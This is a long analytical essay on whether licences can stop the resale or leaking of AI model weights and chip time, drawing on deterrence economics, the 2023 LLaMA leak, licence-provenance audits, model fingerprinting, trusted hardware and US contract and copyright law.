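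Recipients of American food benefits can have an economic right to sell them without having a legal one. They may spend the benefits on groceries but may not legally sell them for cash. Some sell them anyway, with the help of a dishonest shopkeeper. The shopkeeper might charge a recipient's card for $100 of food, hand over $50 and no food, and later collect the full $100 from the government. In this case, the recipient's economic right to sell is worth about fifty cents on the dollar. The ban doesn't prevent the sale, but it makes it less profitable, because without the ban the recipient could have asked for close to $100.

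A licensee may have no legal right to transfer a weights file, an account or a block of chip time. His economic ability to transfer each one depends on whether he can deliver something that works, what is likely to happen to him afterwards, and what a buyer will pay, which may be less for a copy without updates or support. The same distinction applies to the developer, which keeps full legal authority over a leaked file but can no longer expect to decide who uses it.

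### Three hard cases

Suppose a government pays to train a model and keeps ownership of it. Each citizen's share of the model resembles a share of the auditorium on every point in the table. Citizens acquire their shares by birth or by moving to the country, pay for mistakes through their taxes, and can't get rid of their shares without emigrating. Alchian's conjecture therefore applies directly to the officials who pay for the training and guard the weights.

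Whether the weights may be passed on is a separate question. Citizens would be unable to sell their shares whether the government kept the weights on a single secure site or published them under Apache 2.0, which would let anybody copy and sell them. If the government put the model into a company and sold half of the company to investors, that half would be private by Alchian's test, even though the file and the licence terms had not changed.

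A public agency grants a university laboratory 100,000 hours on AI chips, which the laboratory must use within a year and cannot transfer. The grant is better described as a temporary private right in a public asset, much like the lease of a café in a town's auditorium, than as public property. The laboratory had to apply for the grant and can decline it, the agency can withdraw it, and nobody else can use the same hours. It resembles public property because the agency is public and the laboratory pays nothing and cannot sell the hours.

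Alchian's reasoning still predicts that the laboratory will run less valuable experiments than it would if it could sell its hours. Suppose it has 20,000 hours left in the last month, and chip time rents for $2 an hour. If it could sell the hours for $40,000, it would use them only for an experiment worth at least that much. Since it cannot, it may as well run an experiment worth $1,000. Screening is more promising here than with a free download, because writing a proposal takes weeks and referees read it. A laboratory can still effectively sell its hours by running an outsider's job under its own name, perhaps in return for a donation or authorship on the resulting paper.

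A company's paid licence to run model weights on its own servers is plainly a private right. The company negotiated the licence, pays for it, can let it lapse and decides which of its staff may use the model. It cannot transfer the licence, but its shareholders can sell their interest in it indirectly by selling their shares. The legal and economic columns differ most in this case because the company has a complete working copy of the model on its own disks, which it has no legal right to pass on but could pass on with very little physical difficulty. By contrast, the citizen has no file to hand over, and the laboratory has a login that the agency can cancel.

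## Does a ban on transfer stop resale? The argument and a worked model

Someone who has read Alchian might expect a non-transferable licence to keep a company from passing on the weights it runs, for reasons like these:

1. Anyone who resells a licensed thing passes on a right that he holds.
2. A non-transferable licence withholds the power to pass that right on.
3. What may not be sold will rarely be sold.
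4. What the buyer wants is the licensed right itself.
5. So withholding the power to transfer the right prevents resale.

The argument depends mainly on premises 3 and 4, and Alchian asserts neither. His auditorium example needed almost no enforcement, so he never had to ask whether people would obey a ban. But he did write that a person's authority over a thing relies on "some concept of enforcement or inducement to respect the assignment".

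The conclusion is also a little stronger than the premises support. If people rarely sell what they are forbidden to sell, a ban makes resale rare. That may protect a developer's prices, but it is not enough to prevent misuse.

Nobody seems to have published this argument about AI. Chai's *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies Alchian's 1965 article to the inside of a single AI system and does not discuss licences or resale. Chai treats the boundaries between the system's modules as something like property rights, so that its designers can trace a failure to the module that caused it. Chai also holds that a well-designed contract works by leaving a party worse off if it betrays the contract than if it performs, so obedience depends on these consequences rather than on the contract's wording.

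Proposals that consider resale in AI tend to include a way to detect it. *Train 'n Trade* (2023), which proposes a market in model parameters, warns that buyers may publish or resell them, and suggests transaction records and watermarks as remedies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that sellers of advanced chips apply for licences that name the recipient and any intended transfers, backed by fines, criminal charges and bans on future shipments.

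### What the buyer wants

Whether premise 4 is true depends on the buyer. A bank using a model for credit decisions must satisfy auditors and regulators, and it probably wants updates and technical support. It needs a valid licence, so a copy from someone who had no right to sell it is nearly worthless to the bank. A fraudster only needs a file that works. The premise therefore tends to hold for the buyers an issuer worries about least.

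A buyer of compute usually wants the chip time and does not care whose name is on the account. But the cloud company can shut off the login if it notices unusual activity, and a buyer who might lose access halfway through a job will pay less. Premise 4 is partly true for compute because the buyer, unlike the holder of a weights file, depends on the cloud company's continued cooperation.

### When a sale pays

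Premise 3 is a claim about sellers, and the economics of crime offers a way to examine it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, starts from the observation that "obedience to law is not taken for granted". (Becker had worked on a draft in Los Angeles in the summer of 1965, and Alchian was among the economists who commented on it.) On Becker's account, a person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from using his time and resources in some other way. Becker writes the expected utility as

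EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into utility. If the offender cares only about the average amount of money he will end up with, this reduces to Y − pf. For a licensee who is thinking of reselling, the same reasoning gives a simple condition. He sells when

b > v + qL.

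Here b is the price the buyer pays, v is the value to the holder of the use he gives up by selling, and q is the chance that the issuer detects the sale and acts on it. L is what the holder then loses, including damages, forfeited fees and any business that depended on the licence. A ban on transfer affects only the last term, by giving the holder something to lose if the issuer catches him.

Suppose a customer has an allocation of chip time and values an hour of it at $2.50. A buyer offers him $3 for the hour, but he would lose $4 for each resold hour if the cloud company found out. If the chance of detection is one in ten, selling costs him $2.50 plus an expected penalty of $0.40, or $2.90, so he sells. If the chance is one in five, selling costs him $3.30, so he keeps the hour.

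If he would otherwise leave the hour idle, his only cost of selling it is the expected penalty, and he profits until the chance of detection reaches 75%. The cloud company would have to catch resellers six times as often to deter sales of idle hours as to deter sales of hours they would have used. This is a problem for the company because people most want to resell the hours they don't need, and a market in spare capacity already exists.

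The condition assumes that a seller keeps the payment even if the issuer catches him. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to audit companies that customise models for others, uses a variant in which the cheat keeps his gain only if he escapes detection. The table applies both versions to made-up numbers, including a case in which the penalty for selling weights is very large.

| | Price (b) | Own use given up (v) | Loss if caught (L) | Sale pays if q is below | The same, if a caught seller also loses the payment |
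|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hour the holder could use | $3 | $2.50 | $4 | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Idle chip-hour | $3 | $0 | $4 | 75% | 43% |
| Ten copies of a weights file | $20 million | About $0 | $400 million | 5% | 4.8% |

Taking back the payment matters a lot for the idle hour of compute, where the price is nearly as large as the penalty, but hardly at all for weights.

The quantity q is probably the hardest of the four to estimate. In recent chip-smuggling cases, according to *5G CATS* (2026), investigators reconstructed the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later. A cloud company can watch a rented chip more closely than a manufacturer can watch one it has sold, but it may not be able to tell a customer's own job from one the customer is running for a friend. Slow detection also weakens the penalty, because the seller may have spent the money or closed the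 business before being caught.

### Ten copies of a weights file

Now suppose a licensee can sell copies of a restricted model to ten buyers for $2 million each. The licensee keeps a working file, so v is close to zero. If the chance of detection over the whole scheme is 5%, the penalty must exceed $400 million for the expected loss to outweigh the $20 million from the sales.

This result depends on what the 5% refers to. If each sale has its own 5% chance of exposing the seller, the chance that at least one of the ten exposes him is about 40%, and a penalty of $50 million is enough. The arithmetic in *ReplayAudit* works the same way. If an auditor checks ten records out of 200 at random, a cheat who falsifies one record faces a 5% chance of detection, and the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain. If he falsifies ten records, a penalty of 1.45 times the gain is enough.

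But a single fixed penalty can also encourage larger schemes. With a penalty of $45 million and a 5% risk per sale, selling one copy would earn the licensee $2 million against an expected loss of $2.25 million, so he would not do it. He would sell ten, earning $20 million against an expected loss of about $18 million, because he can lose the $45 million only once. An issuer can avoid this by making the penalty grow with the number of copies sold.

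Treating the ten risks as independent may be too optimistic, since buyers of forbidden copies would help to hide the scheme and are unlikely to report the seller. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), which proposes a system for catching false reports in supply chains, uses a similar deterrence condition and warns that parties who cover for one another reduce the chance of detection and so raise the penalty required.

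The issuer could try to deter resale by writing an enormous penalty into the licence. Becker's analysis implies that if offenders respond only to the probability of punishment multiplied by its size, halving the probability and doubling the punishment deters them equally well and saves money on policing. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) applies this logic to a related problem, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. It proves that if detection is reliable enough, some penalty is always large enough to deter the competitor completely, but it also finds that such penalties leave users worse off.

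But a penalty deters people only up to the amount they can lose. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if he has too little money to pay what a court awards. In the example with ten buyers, suppose the licensee is a start-up worth $50 million. Even if the contract sets damages at $400 million, the start-up can lose only $50 million, so the chance of detection has to rise from 5% to 40% to have the same effect. An employee who sells a copy for himself may have far less money to lose, though prison can deter people who have none.

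*Reclaiming "Open AI"* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies hosting a model post collateral in advance. The developer would hide a distinct set of secret questions and answers, called a fingerprint, in each copy. An inspector who suspects a hosting service of using the model without authorisation would ask the service the secret questions. If the service gives the secret answers and has no record of permission, the company that posted the collateral can lose it.

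If fingerprints raised the chance of detection to 50%, the licensee with ten buyers would need to post a little over $40 million, which many honest customers could not afford either. Inspectors would also struggle to query a model that a buyer runs privately, so the scheme should work better against commercial rivals than against criminals. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may not stop sophisticated attackers, and that it is difficult to make fingerprints that are both hard to notice and hard to remove.

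It is less clear how far an issuer should rely on severe penalties, even against sellers who can pay them. On Becker's account, people who like risk respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size, and people who dislike risk do the reverse. Becker cites studies by Smigel and Ehrlich of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which probability usually had the larger effect. That evidence is old and concerns crimes such as burglary and robbery. An established software company may well fear ruin more than a burglar does. If so, a small chance of a huge penalty would deter it more than the condition predicts.

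### Every buyer is a possible seller

The figure of $20 million assumes that ten buyers will each pay $2 million, even though the first of them could copy the file for the other nine. Arrow (1962) described this as a general problem with selling information in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. He wrote that without special legal protection, any one purchaser can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost. He thought that legal property rights could provide only a partial barrier.

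Arrow argued that an owner without legal protection can keep an effective monopoly on information only by using it himself. A developer that keeps its weights private and sells hosted access does roughly this. Arrow pointed out that the information may then be used poorly, since the owner may not be the person who can exploit it best. Hosted access reduces this problem because customers can use the model for their own purposes.

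In *Reselling Information*, Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2020) worked out how far resale lowers the price. In their simplest case, one seller has information that two buyers value equally, and any two of the three bargain when they happen to meet. If the buyers could not resell, each would pay half of what the information is worth to him. If they can resell, then once one buyer has the information, the other can get it from either that buyer or the original seller, and both fear losing the sale.

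Suppose a copy is worth $4 million to each buyer and everyone discounts the future at 10% a year. Without resale, each buyer pays $2 million. With resale, the formula in *Reselling Information* gives the second buyer a price of about $330,000 if each pair meets once a year on average, and about $33,000 if they meet once a month. So the price of a copy falls as the number of holders grows, and falls faster where buyers and sellers can find each other easily. In a secret market for stolen weights, they would probably meet rarely at first.

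This reduces the original licensee's incentive to sell. If only the first sale brings in much money, b is closer to $2 million than to $20 million, and at a 5% chance of detection a penalty of a little over $40 million deters him. But the issuer then has to prevent that first sale, because it creates the competitor that drives the price down. Later sales may be easy to deter, since nobody will risk much for $33,000, but by then the price is too low to stop many people from buying, and some holders may give the file away.

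The seller may also be able to recover the larger sum. Ali and colleagues found that he can earn as much as if resale were impossible by selling tokens to all but one of the buyers before he releases any information. The tokens have no value in themselves, but buyers pay for them because only a buyer without a token has to pay the high price for the first copy, while the others can wait and get the information almost free. The scheme needs no enforceable contract, which might suit an illegal seller, although his customers would have to pay a known contract-breaker before they received the information.

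### What the condition leaves out

Ali and colleagues assume that nobody minds if others also have the information, but a licensee that competes with the buyers does mind. Falconer, Ratha and colleagues (2025), in *Selling Information to a Competitor*, found that selling can still be profitable when it helps a rival, but that the seller should withhold the information if his competitive loss exceeds its value to the buyer. In the weights example, a licensee that expected to lose $25 million in profits to the ten buyers would refuse their $20 million even if it had no chance of being caught.

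An issuer cannot always count on this protection. The licensee loses little by selling to a company in another industry, or to a criminal group that doesn't compete with it. An employee who copies the file loses even less, because the damage falls on the employer.

L can include the loss of reputation, which may be much larger than the formal penalty. Suppose a customer resells 1,000 idle chip-hours at $3 each and would lose a discount worth $100,000 if the cloud company caught him. He would lose $100 per resold hour, so a detection rate of just over 3% is enough to deter him, compared with 75% when the loss was only $4 per hour. *ECO/CPO-DAG* notes that repeated dealings of this kind strengthen deterrence. However, a gain that extends beyond one deal weakens it, and a seller of forbidden copies can also build a good reputation among people who want more of them.

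Loyalty also limits resale, since many licensees would keep their word even if selling were profitable and safe. Becker includes a person's willingness to break the law in a catch-all variable, along with factors such as income from legal work. Loyalty protects a file less well as more people gain access to it. If 200 employees can copy the weights, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to sell them in a given year, the chance that at least one is willing is about 18%.

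An issuer can also try to lower b by making premise 4 true, so that the thing is useless to a buyer without the issuer's permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes AI chips that need a renewable cryptographic key. Each key unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another. Smuggled chips would soon stop working properly, so a buyer would presumably offer less for them.

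Cheng and colleagues want to do the same with weights by distributing a file that gives good answers only to requests the developer has authorised. Someone who has the whole file can find a simple permission check and remove it, so the developer would have to entangle the check with the model's computation so thoroughly that removing it cost more than the model was worth. Their first practical version instead uses fingerprints and collateral to punish unauthorised use after it happens.

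## Copying: why model weights do not behave like land or shares

A ban on resale is harder to enforce for model weights than for shares or land. Suppose the owners of Alchian's theatre agreed that nobody may sell a share without the others' consent, and one of them secretly sold a share to a stranger. The stranger would get little for his money, because the theatre pays dividends to the people on its register and the company secretary won't add his name. A landlord who has forbidden a tenant to pass on the lease can walk past the house and see who is living there. But a licensee who secretly sells a copy of a model's weights gives the buyer a file that works as well as the original, and the developer doesn't see the sale or the buyer's use of the file.

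### What a share has that a file lacks

Each share in a company has one holder at a time, so the company can detect invalid claims by counting. If it has issued 1,000 shares and receives dividend claims on 1,001, at least one must be wrong. A developer that has licensed its model weights to fifty companies can't detect extra copies this way. There could be fifty copies of the file or five thousand, and the developer's records would look the same.

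The theatre can also use the register to turn the buyer away, because everything he wants from the share, such as dividends and votes, has to come from the theatre. A developer can keep a list of licensees too, but the weights run just as well for people who are not on it. Having a copy doesn't prove that someone has a licence, since licensed and stolen copies are identical unless the developer has marked them.

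The seller of share 417 no longer has it, so he gets no more dividends from it and can't produce it if the company asks to see it. A licensee who sells a copy of the weights keeps his own, so an auditor who visits him will still find the file he is supposed to have.

The contrast is sharpest once somebody has broken the ban. A court can undo the sale of a share by ordering the company to go on treating the seller as its owner, which leaves the buyer with nothing. For a leaked file, the court can order people to delete their copies, but only people it can identify, and none of them can prove that he has deleted the last one. (Such orders are still useful against established companies, which are easy to find and have something to lose.)

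### The leak of LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, its first Llama model, to researchers only. CyberScoop reported that Meta planned to approve them case by case, and that somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, the following month. Copies spread through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. One person submitted a request to add a torrent link to Meta's own public code page.

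Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote in a letter to Meta's chief executive (US Senate, 2023) that the full LLaMA model had appeared on BitTorrent within days of its announcement. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, so at two bytes per parameter the file would have been about 130 gigabytes, small enough for many laptops to store.

Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* made permission to use the model personal, non-transferable, non-sublicensable and revocable, and any attempt to assign it without Meta's consent ended it automatically. Yet the same clause allowed researchers to reproduce and distribute the model for non-commercial research if they included the licence and an attribution notice. A researcher who sent a copy to a colleague on those terms was arguably within his rights, but it is hard to say the same of someone who posted a public link on 4chan. Meta could terminate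 any licence by giving notice, but terminating the leaker's would not have removed the copies others had already downloaded.

The link was free, so the weights were given away rather than sold, and a penalty set to wipe out a reseller's profit might not have prevented it. The screening may well have worked on nearly everyone Meta approved, but one failure was enough for the weights to leak.

Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and whether it had sent takedown notices. They also asked whether it had considered offering hosted access or letting researchers work with the model in a restricted environment that Meta controlled. Either would have let researchers use the model without Meta giving them the file.

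Meta has since moved away from sharing weights with a selected group, and in July 2023 it released Llama 2 openly. Fortune (2023) noted two exceptions in the terms: the 700-million-user condition and a ban on using the model to improve other large language models. Meta released later Llama models on similarly open terms.

Meta has followed a more mixed policy with its newer models, letting the public download some and keeping others in-house. Muse Spark was proprietary when Meta announced it on 8 April 2026, in *Introducing Muse Spark*. Six months later, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, built from an August version of the same model, after concluding that it met its own safety thresholds for release. Meta still keeps the more advanced Muse Wonder to itself. The leak may not be the reason for this policy, since Meta's chief AI scientist had also called open models key to its commercial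 success, according to the senators' letter.

### Whether the terms travel with the copies

Most copying of models, unlike the leak, is open and lawful. Two audits led by James Jewitt of Queen's University in Canada examined whether licence terms stay with a model when it is copied openly.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. They matched datasets to models on Hugging Face using the training datasets listed on the models' pages, then searched GitHub for applications that load those models. They sorted the licence labels into seven categories and checked whether each category was still present further along the chain.

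In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three items had no declared licence. In the 87,639 chains where all three had a declared licence, 37.5% lost at least one licence category along the way. Permissive terms carried through from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while each category with heavier obligations did so less than 7% of the time.

Licences written specially for machine learning, such as Llama's, are the most relevant to attempts to restrict a model. Only 4.2% of transitions from model to application kept a licence of this type, and 77.9% ended in a permissive label. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence switched to another type.

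These figures probably overstate how often people break the terms. An application on GitHub often contains a line of code that fetches the model by name, not a copy of the weights, so a permissive label on the application may describe only the programmer's own code. Whoever runs it still downloads the model from a page with the original licence. Jewitt and colleagues recorded labels, not the full legal text. Even so, someone who reads only the application's licence would not learn that the model it uses has restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues write that "a restrictive license is not enforcement", so they advise owners to combine licences with contracts or controlled access.

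The other audit examined a duty that is much easier to meet. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 require anyone who passes on a model to include the licence text and copyright notices. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 2026) assembled 124,278 supply chains and found that 93.4% of the model repositories had no licence file, compared with 39.8% of the applications. Some models stated their terms elsewhere, but among 4,077 models with permissive labels, only 3.2% included both the full licence text and a copyright notice.

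A programmer can't pass on a notice that the model didn't include, so the researchers measured preservation separately, using only models that had both documents. They looked for each model's copyright notice in the applications that used it, ignoring differences in punctuation and capital letters. The notice appeared in 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links, or 5.75%.

Both audits cover openly shared models and measure the loss of licence terms, not secret resale. They also depend on models with declared training data, which make up only 7.1% of those on Hugging Face. Many of the programmers who dropped a notice were presumably careless, whereas a bank that has negotiated a $100,000 licence has lawyers to remind it of the conditions. The evidence is more worrying for a licence like Llama's, which relies on each person who passes on the files to include the agreement meant to bind the next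 recipient.

### Recognising an altered copy

Once the labels are gone, an investigator has to examine the model itself. Simply comparing files fails if somebody has changed the weights, which people routinely do for innocent reasons. They fine-tune a model by training it further, quantize it by storing each number less precisely, prune it by removing parts, or merge its weights with another model's. A fingerprint has to survive these changes, whether the developer hid it in the model or it arose during training.

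Clues to a model's origin sometimes lie outside its weights. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of reuse were blank. (Among the 500 most downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found an explicit licence for 85%.) Each model usually comes with a configuration file that tells the software how to build it, and the settings in this file change in predictable ways when somebody adapts the model. By combining these settings with the tags on the model's page, Ajibode and colleagues raised the number of chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. The method works well for models whose uploaders didn't fill in the form, but it is less promising against someone who wants to conceal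 where a model came from, because they can edit the settings and tags.

Fingerprints taken from the model's numbers or behaviour are harder to remove. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several on models that people had fine-tuned, pruned, quantized or merged. The older methods that compare the stored weights directly failed on pruned models. One measured almost no similarity between original and copy, and another scored below 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper's own method follows the computation inside the model as it runs and scored close to 1 on every fine-tuned copy.

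Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, put the same 250 factual prompts to each model and recorded the words that its later layers ranked highest. They compared two models by dividing the number of words their lists shared by the number of different words on the two lists combined. Two ten-word lists that share eight words contain twelve different words, so they score 8/12, or 0.67.

| Models compared | Similarity |
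|---|---|
| Original and a copy compressed to 8 bits per number | 0.92 |
| Original and a copy compressed to 4 bits per number | 0.82 to 0.85 |
| The most similar pair of different models in the reference group | 0.81 |
| Models trained independently on identical data | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned models with the same base | 0.39 |
| Models with no documented relationship | 0.22 |

The method identifies the 8-bit copy comfortably, but a 4-bit copy may score only a hundredth higher than the closest pair of different models. Fine-tuned relatives score lower on average than models trained separately on the same data, so a high score can reflect similar training rather than copying. Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the base models of five models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The correct base model always ranked first or second, but it came first only once, for an average rank of 1.8.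 This would help an investigator decide where to look, but it is hardly enough to justify a large penalty.

Fingerprints of this kind come from the model's own training, so all unaltered copies have the same one. They may show that a hosting company is running a restricted model, but not which licensee supplied it. Identifying the licensee requires a different hidden mark in each customer's copy, as Cheng and colleagues proposed. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a way to generate such marks, which remained effective after quantization. Most of the marked models also kept them after further training on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical conversations. The mark in a leaked copy would show which licensee it came from, although a thief might have stolen it from that licensee's systems.

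An investigator often can't inspect the suspect model's file and has to rely on the model's answers. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) proposes marks for this situation. Its merging tests vary the marked model's share of the mixture from 90% down to 10%, and at the lower end it isn't obvious that the result should still count as a copy. It is also unclear how well identification works on larger models. *AttnDiff* (2026), which identifies models by their patterns of attention, was tested on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, whereas Muse Spark Open has 816 billion.

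### Keeping the weights under seal

A developer can try to keep the licensee from ever having a usable file to copy, instead of tracing copies afterwards. It delivers the weights encrypted and releases the key only to a machine built to keep the decrypted weights inside. The licensee can copy the encrypted file, but the copies are useless without the key.

The machine needs a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read, even if an intruder or the owner controls the operating system. The developer is usually far away and has to know that the environment is real before it sends the key. It finds out through attestation, which works roughly as follows:

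1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and vouches for that key with a certificate.
2. When the protected software starts, the chip computes a hash of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The chip signs the hash and sends it to the developer.
4. The developer checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the hash matches a program it has approved.
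5. If both checks succeed, the developer sends the decryption key through an encrypted channel, and the machine unlocks the weights inside the protected area.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) similarly describes the central check, in which a hash identifies the program to a remote party. Graphics chips do most of a large model's calculation, so the protection must cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this works on recent Nvidia hardware. The main processor and the graphics chip each supply a signed report, and the graphics chip releases its session keys only after the whole chain of signatures passes. The connections between chips are encrypted.

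This restores much of what made share 417 easy to police. Suppose a developer has released keys to fifty sealed servers. It knows that fifty working copies exist outside its own premises, and it can list the machines. A licensee who sells one of his servers gives up a valuable working copy. If the keys expire each month, the developer can also end a buyer's use by withholding the next key. A key that never expires would free the customer from this monthly dependence, but the developer could no longer end the customer's use this way.

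Unlike a share register, the list can miss a change of holder, because attestation identifies a chip and a program but not the person using them. If a licensee sells a whole server and the buyer runs the same software, the reports may look the same. The developer would need some other check, such as a visit or evidence of the machine's location.

Speed used to be a serious objection to trusted hardware, but it is probably no longer the main obstacle. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argued in April that trusted hardware was practical for smaller models but that the largest would have to wait until the protection covered graphics chips. It relied on 2025 research into protected main processors, in which graphics chips were on average twelve times as fast. The slowdown is much smaller with Nvidia's protected graphics chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from encrypting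 traffic between the processors at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

The developer still has to trust the manufacturer to protect its signing keys and to have designed the chip properly, because a forged report would look genuine. If the server is in a cloud company's data centre, the developer may have to trust that company's part of the system too. The approved program matters just as much, because attestation shows only which program is running, not whether it is safe. If a mistake let the program write the weights to an ordinary disk, it would still pass every check. For this reason, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes limits on what can enter and leave the protected area among the basic elements of such a system.

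According to *CloakLM* (2026), "sealed" weights sit unencrypted in the graphics chip's memory because decrypting them at every use would slow the chip too much. The hardware protects them by controlling who may read that memory, so any failure of that control would expose them. The risk is probably greater when the machine is in the customer's own building, where he can examine it unobserved for years.

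But customers increasingly want models in their own buildings. In December 2026, Wheatley reported in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that Amazon's cloud business and the AI developer Anthropic were offering this. A developer that does so must either hand over the weights as an ordinary file or install a machine that keeps them locked. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2026) proposes the second approach for office workstations and personal computers, tying each licence to one device so that the weights won't work on another. The proposal is a design rather than a tested product, and Vinjam has applied for patents on several parts of the wider system.

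Sealed servers protect only the copies inside them. If the developer keeps an unsealed copy for its own engineers, a thief or a disloyal employee can take it. A customer can also give outsiders access to the model without breaking the seal, because they can use it without having the weights.

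## What a non-transfer clause on weights can enforce in law

Suppose a developer licenses the weights of an unreleased model to a logistics company for $100,000 a year, under a contract that forbids the company to assign the licence, grant sublicences or pass on copies. The company secretly sells a copy to a trader for $30,000. The trader uses it for a few months and then posts it on a public website, where a student downloads it. Under the rule of privity, a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so the developer needs some other right to stop the trader or the student, neither of whom it has dealt with. Its position in the United States is roughly as follows.

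| Legal ground | Logistics company | Trader, who knew of the breach | Student, who downloaded the public copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Strong | None, though the developer could accuse him of helping to cause the breach | None, unless the student accepted the terms |
| Copyright in the weights | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Trade secrets | Strong, if the developer kept the weights confidential | Strong, for the same reason | Weak, once copies are widely available |

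### The company that signed

The developer can sue the logistics company for breach of contract, but it may not recover much. Damages normally compensate for a loss. If the trader would otherwise have bought a licence, the developer lost $100,000 a year. If the developer would have refused him as a safety risk, it lost no sale, and the harm he does with the model falls mostly on other people. The contract can set damages in advance, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum far above any reasonable estimate of the loss. A developer therefore can't rely on a $400 million penalty, even if deterrence would require it.

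Many licensees never sign anything. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) explains that American courts usually enforce online terms that users had to click to accept, but not terms that were merely posted somewhere on the site. Meta's official Llama page requires such a click, but someone who downloads a re-uploaded copy without the terms may never have agreed to anything. Schoenherr's *Licences for local AI models* (2025) says that under Austrian law the developer would have to prove that a contract exists, and the user has little reason to help.

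The US Copyright Act can also defeat a contract claim, because it overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright. Congress deliberately left some things unprotected, such as facts and methods, and a company that could restrict copying them by contract would create a monopoly that Congress had refused. American courts disagree about which contract claims the Act overrides. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database of telephone listings, because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. In 2022 another appeals court stopped the lyrics website Genius from enforcing its terms against Google, which Genius accused of copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court treated its contract claim as equivalent to a copyright claim.

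Judge William Alsup went further in 2024, in the social media company X's suit against Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. He ruled that X was trying to set up a private copyright system through terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users. But he distinguished these terms from a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate at arm's length, so the logistics company would have trouble using his reasoning as a defence. The company also promised to pay, which Henderson and Lemley say makes a contract less likely to be held unenforceable under most courts' tests. Someone who clicked "I Accept" on a free download has a better defence.

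Henderson and Lemley expect terms against competition to be the most vulnerable and terms against harmful uses to fare better. A ban on impersonating people, for example, concerns privacy more than copying. By the same reasoning, a ban on redistribution is fairly vulnerable because copyright covers copying and distribution. A ban on assigning the contract should be safer because it only determines whom the developer has to deal with. For a developer worried about misuse, a ban on fraud may be easier to defend in court than a ban on redistribution, but it is harder to police.

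Developers have another reason to avoid these lawsuits. Many of them trained their models on websites whose terms forbade it, and a developer that persuades a court to enforce such terms strictly may then lose a similar case brought against it. In 2025 Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use, although some had suspended accounts.

### Whether anyone owns the numbers

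If the developer held copyright in the weights, it could sue the trader and the student even though neither agreed to anything. Henderson and Lemley think the developer probably doesn't hold copyright. American copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office has refused to register images that a machine produced from a person's written prompt, which it compares to instructions given to a commissioned artist. A developer similarly chooses the training data and methods, but the training process sets the billions of individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

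The obvious objection is that copyright already protects files that no human wrote by hand. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into object code, the ones and zeros that the computer runs, and copying object code is infringement even though hardly anyone can read it. A person who copies a weights file also takes all of it, whereas many of the cases that denied protection to functional parts of software involved someone who copied only an interface. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a person wrote, while weights have no human-written original. Their view is probably the better one, but it isn't certain to win, because a developer could argue that its staff made thousands of creative choices about data and training. A court might be receptive to that argument if someone had copied a $100 million model outright.

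A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. American law protects a collection if somebody selected or arranged it creatively, but taking nearly everything available on the internet is hardly creative. A copyright claim in the software that runs the model is more promising but of little practical use, because the student can run the same weights with someone else's program.

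After LLaMA leaked, Meta came close to testing whether copyright protects weights. It sent takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US statute that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing material. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests. The statute also forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. If weights have no copyright, a customer who breaks into a sealed server to extract them might not violate that provision, though he would still break his contract.

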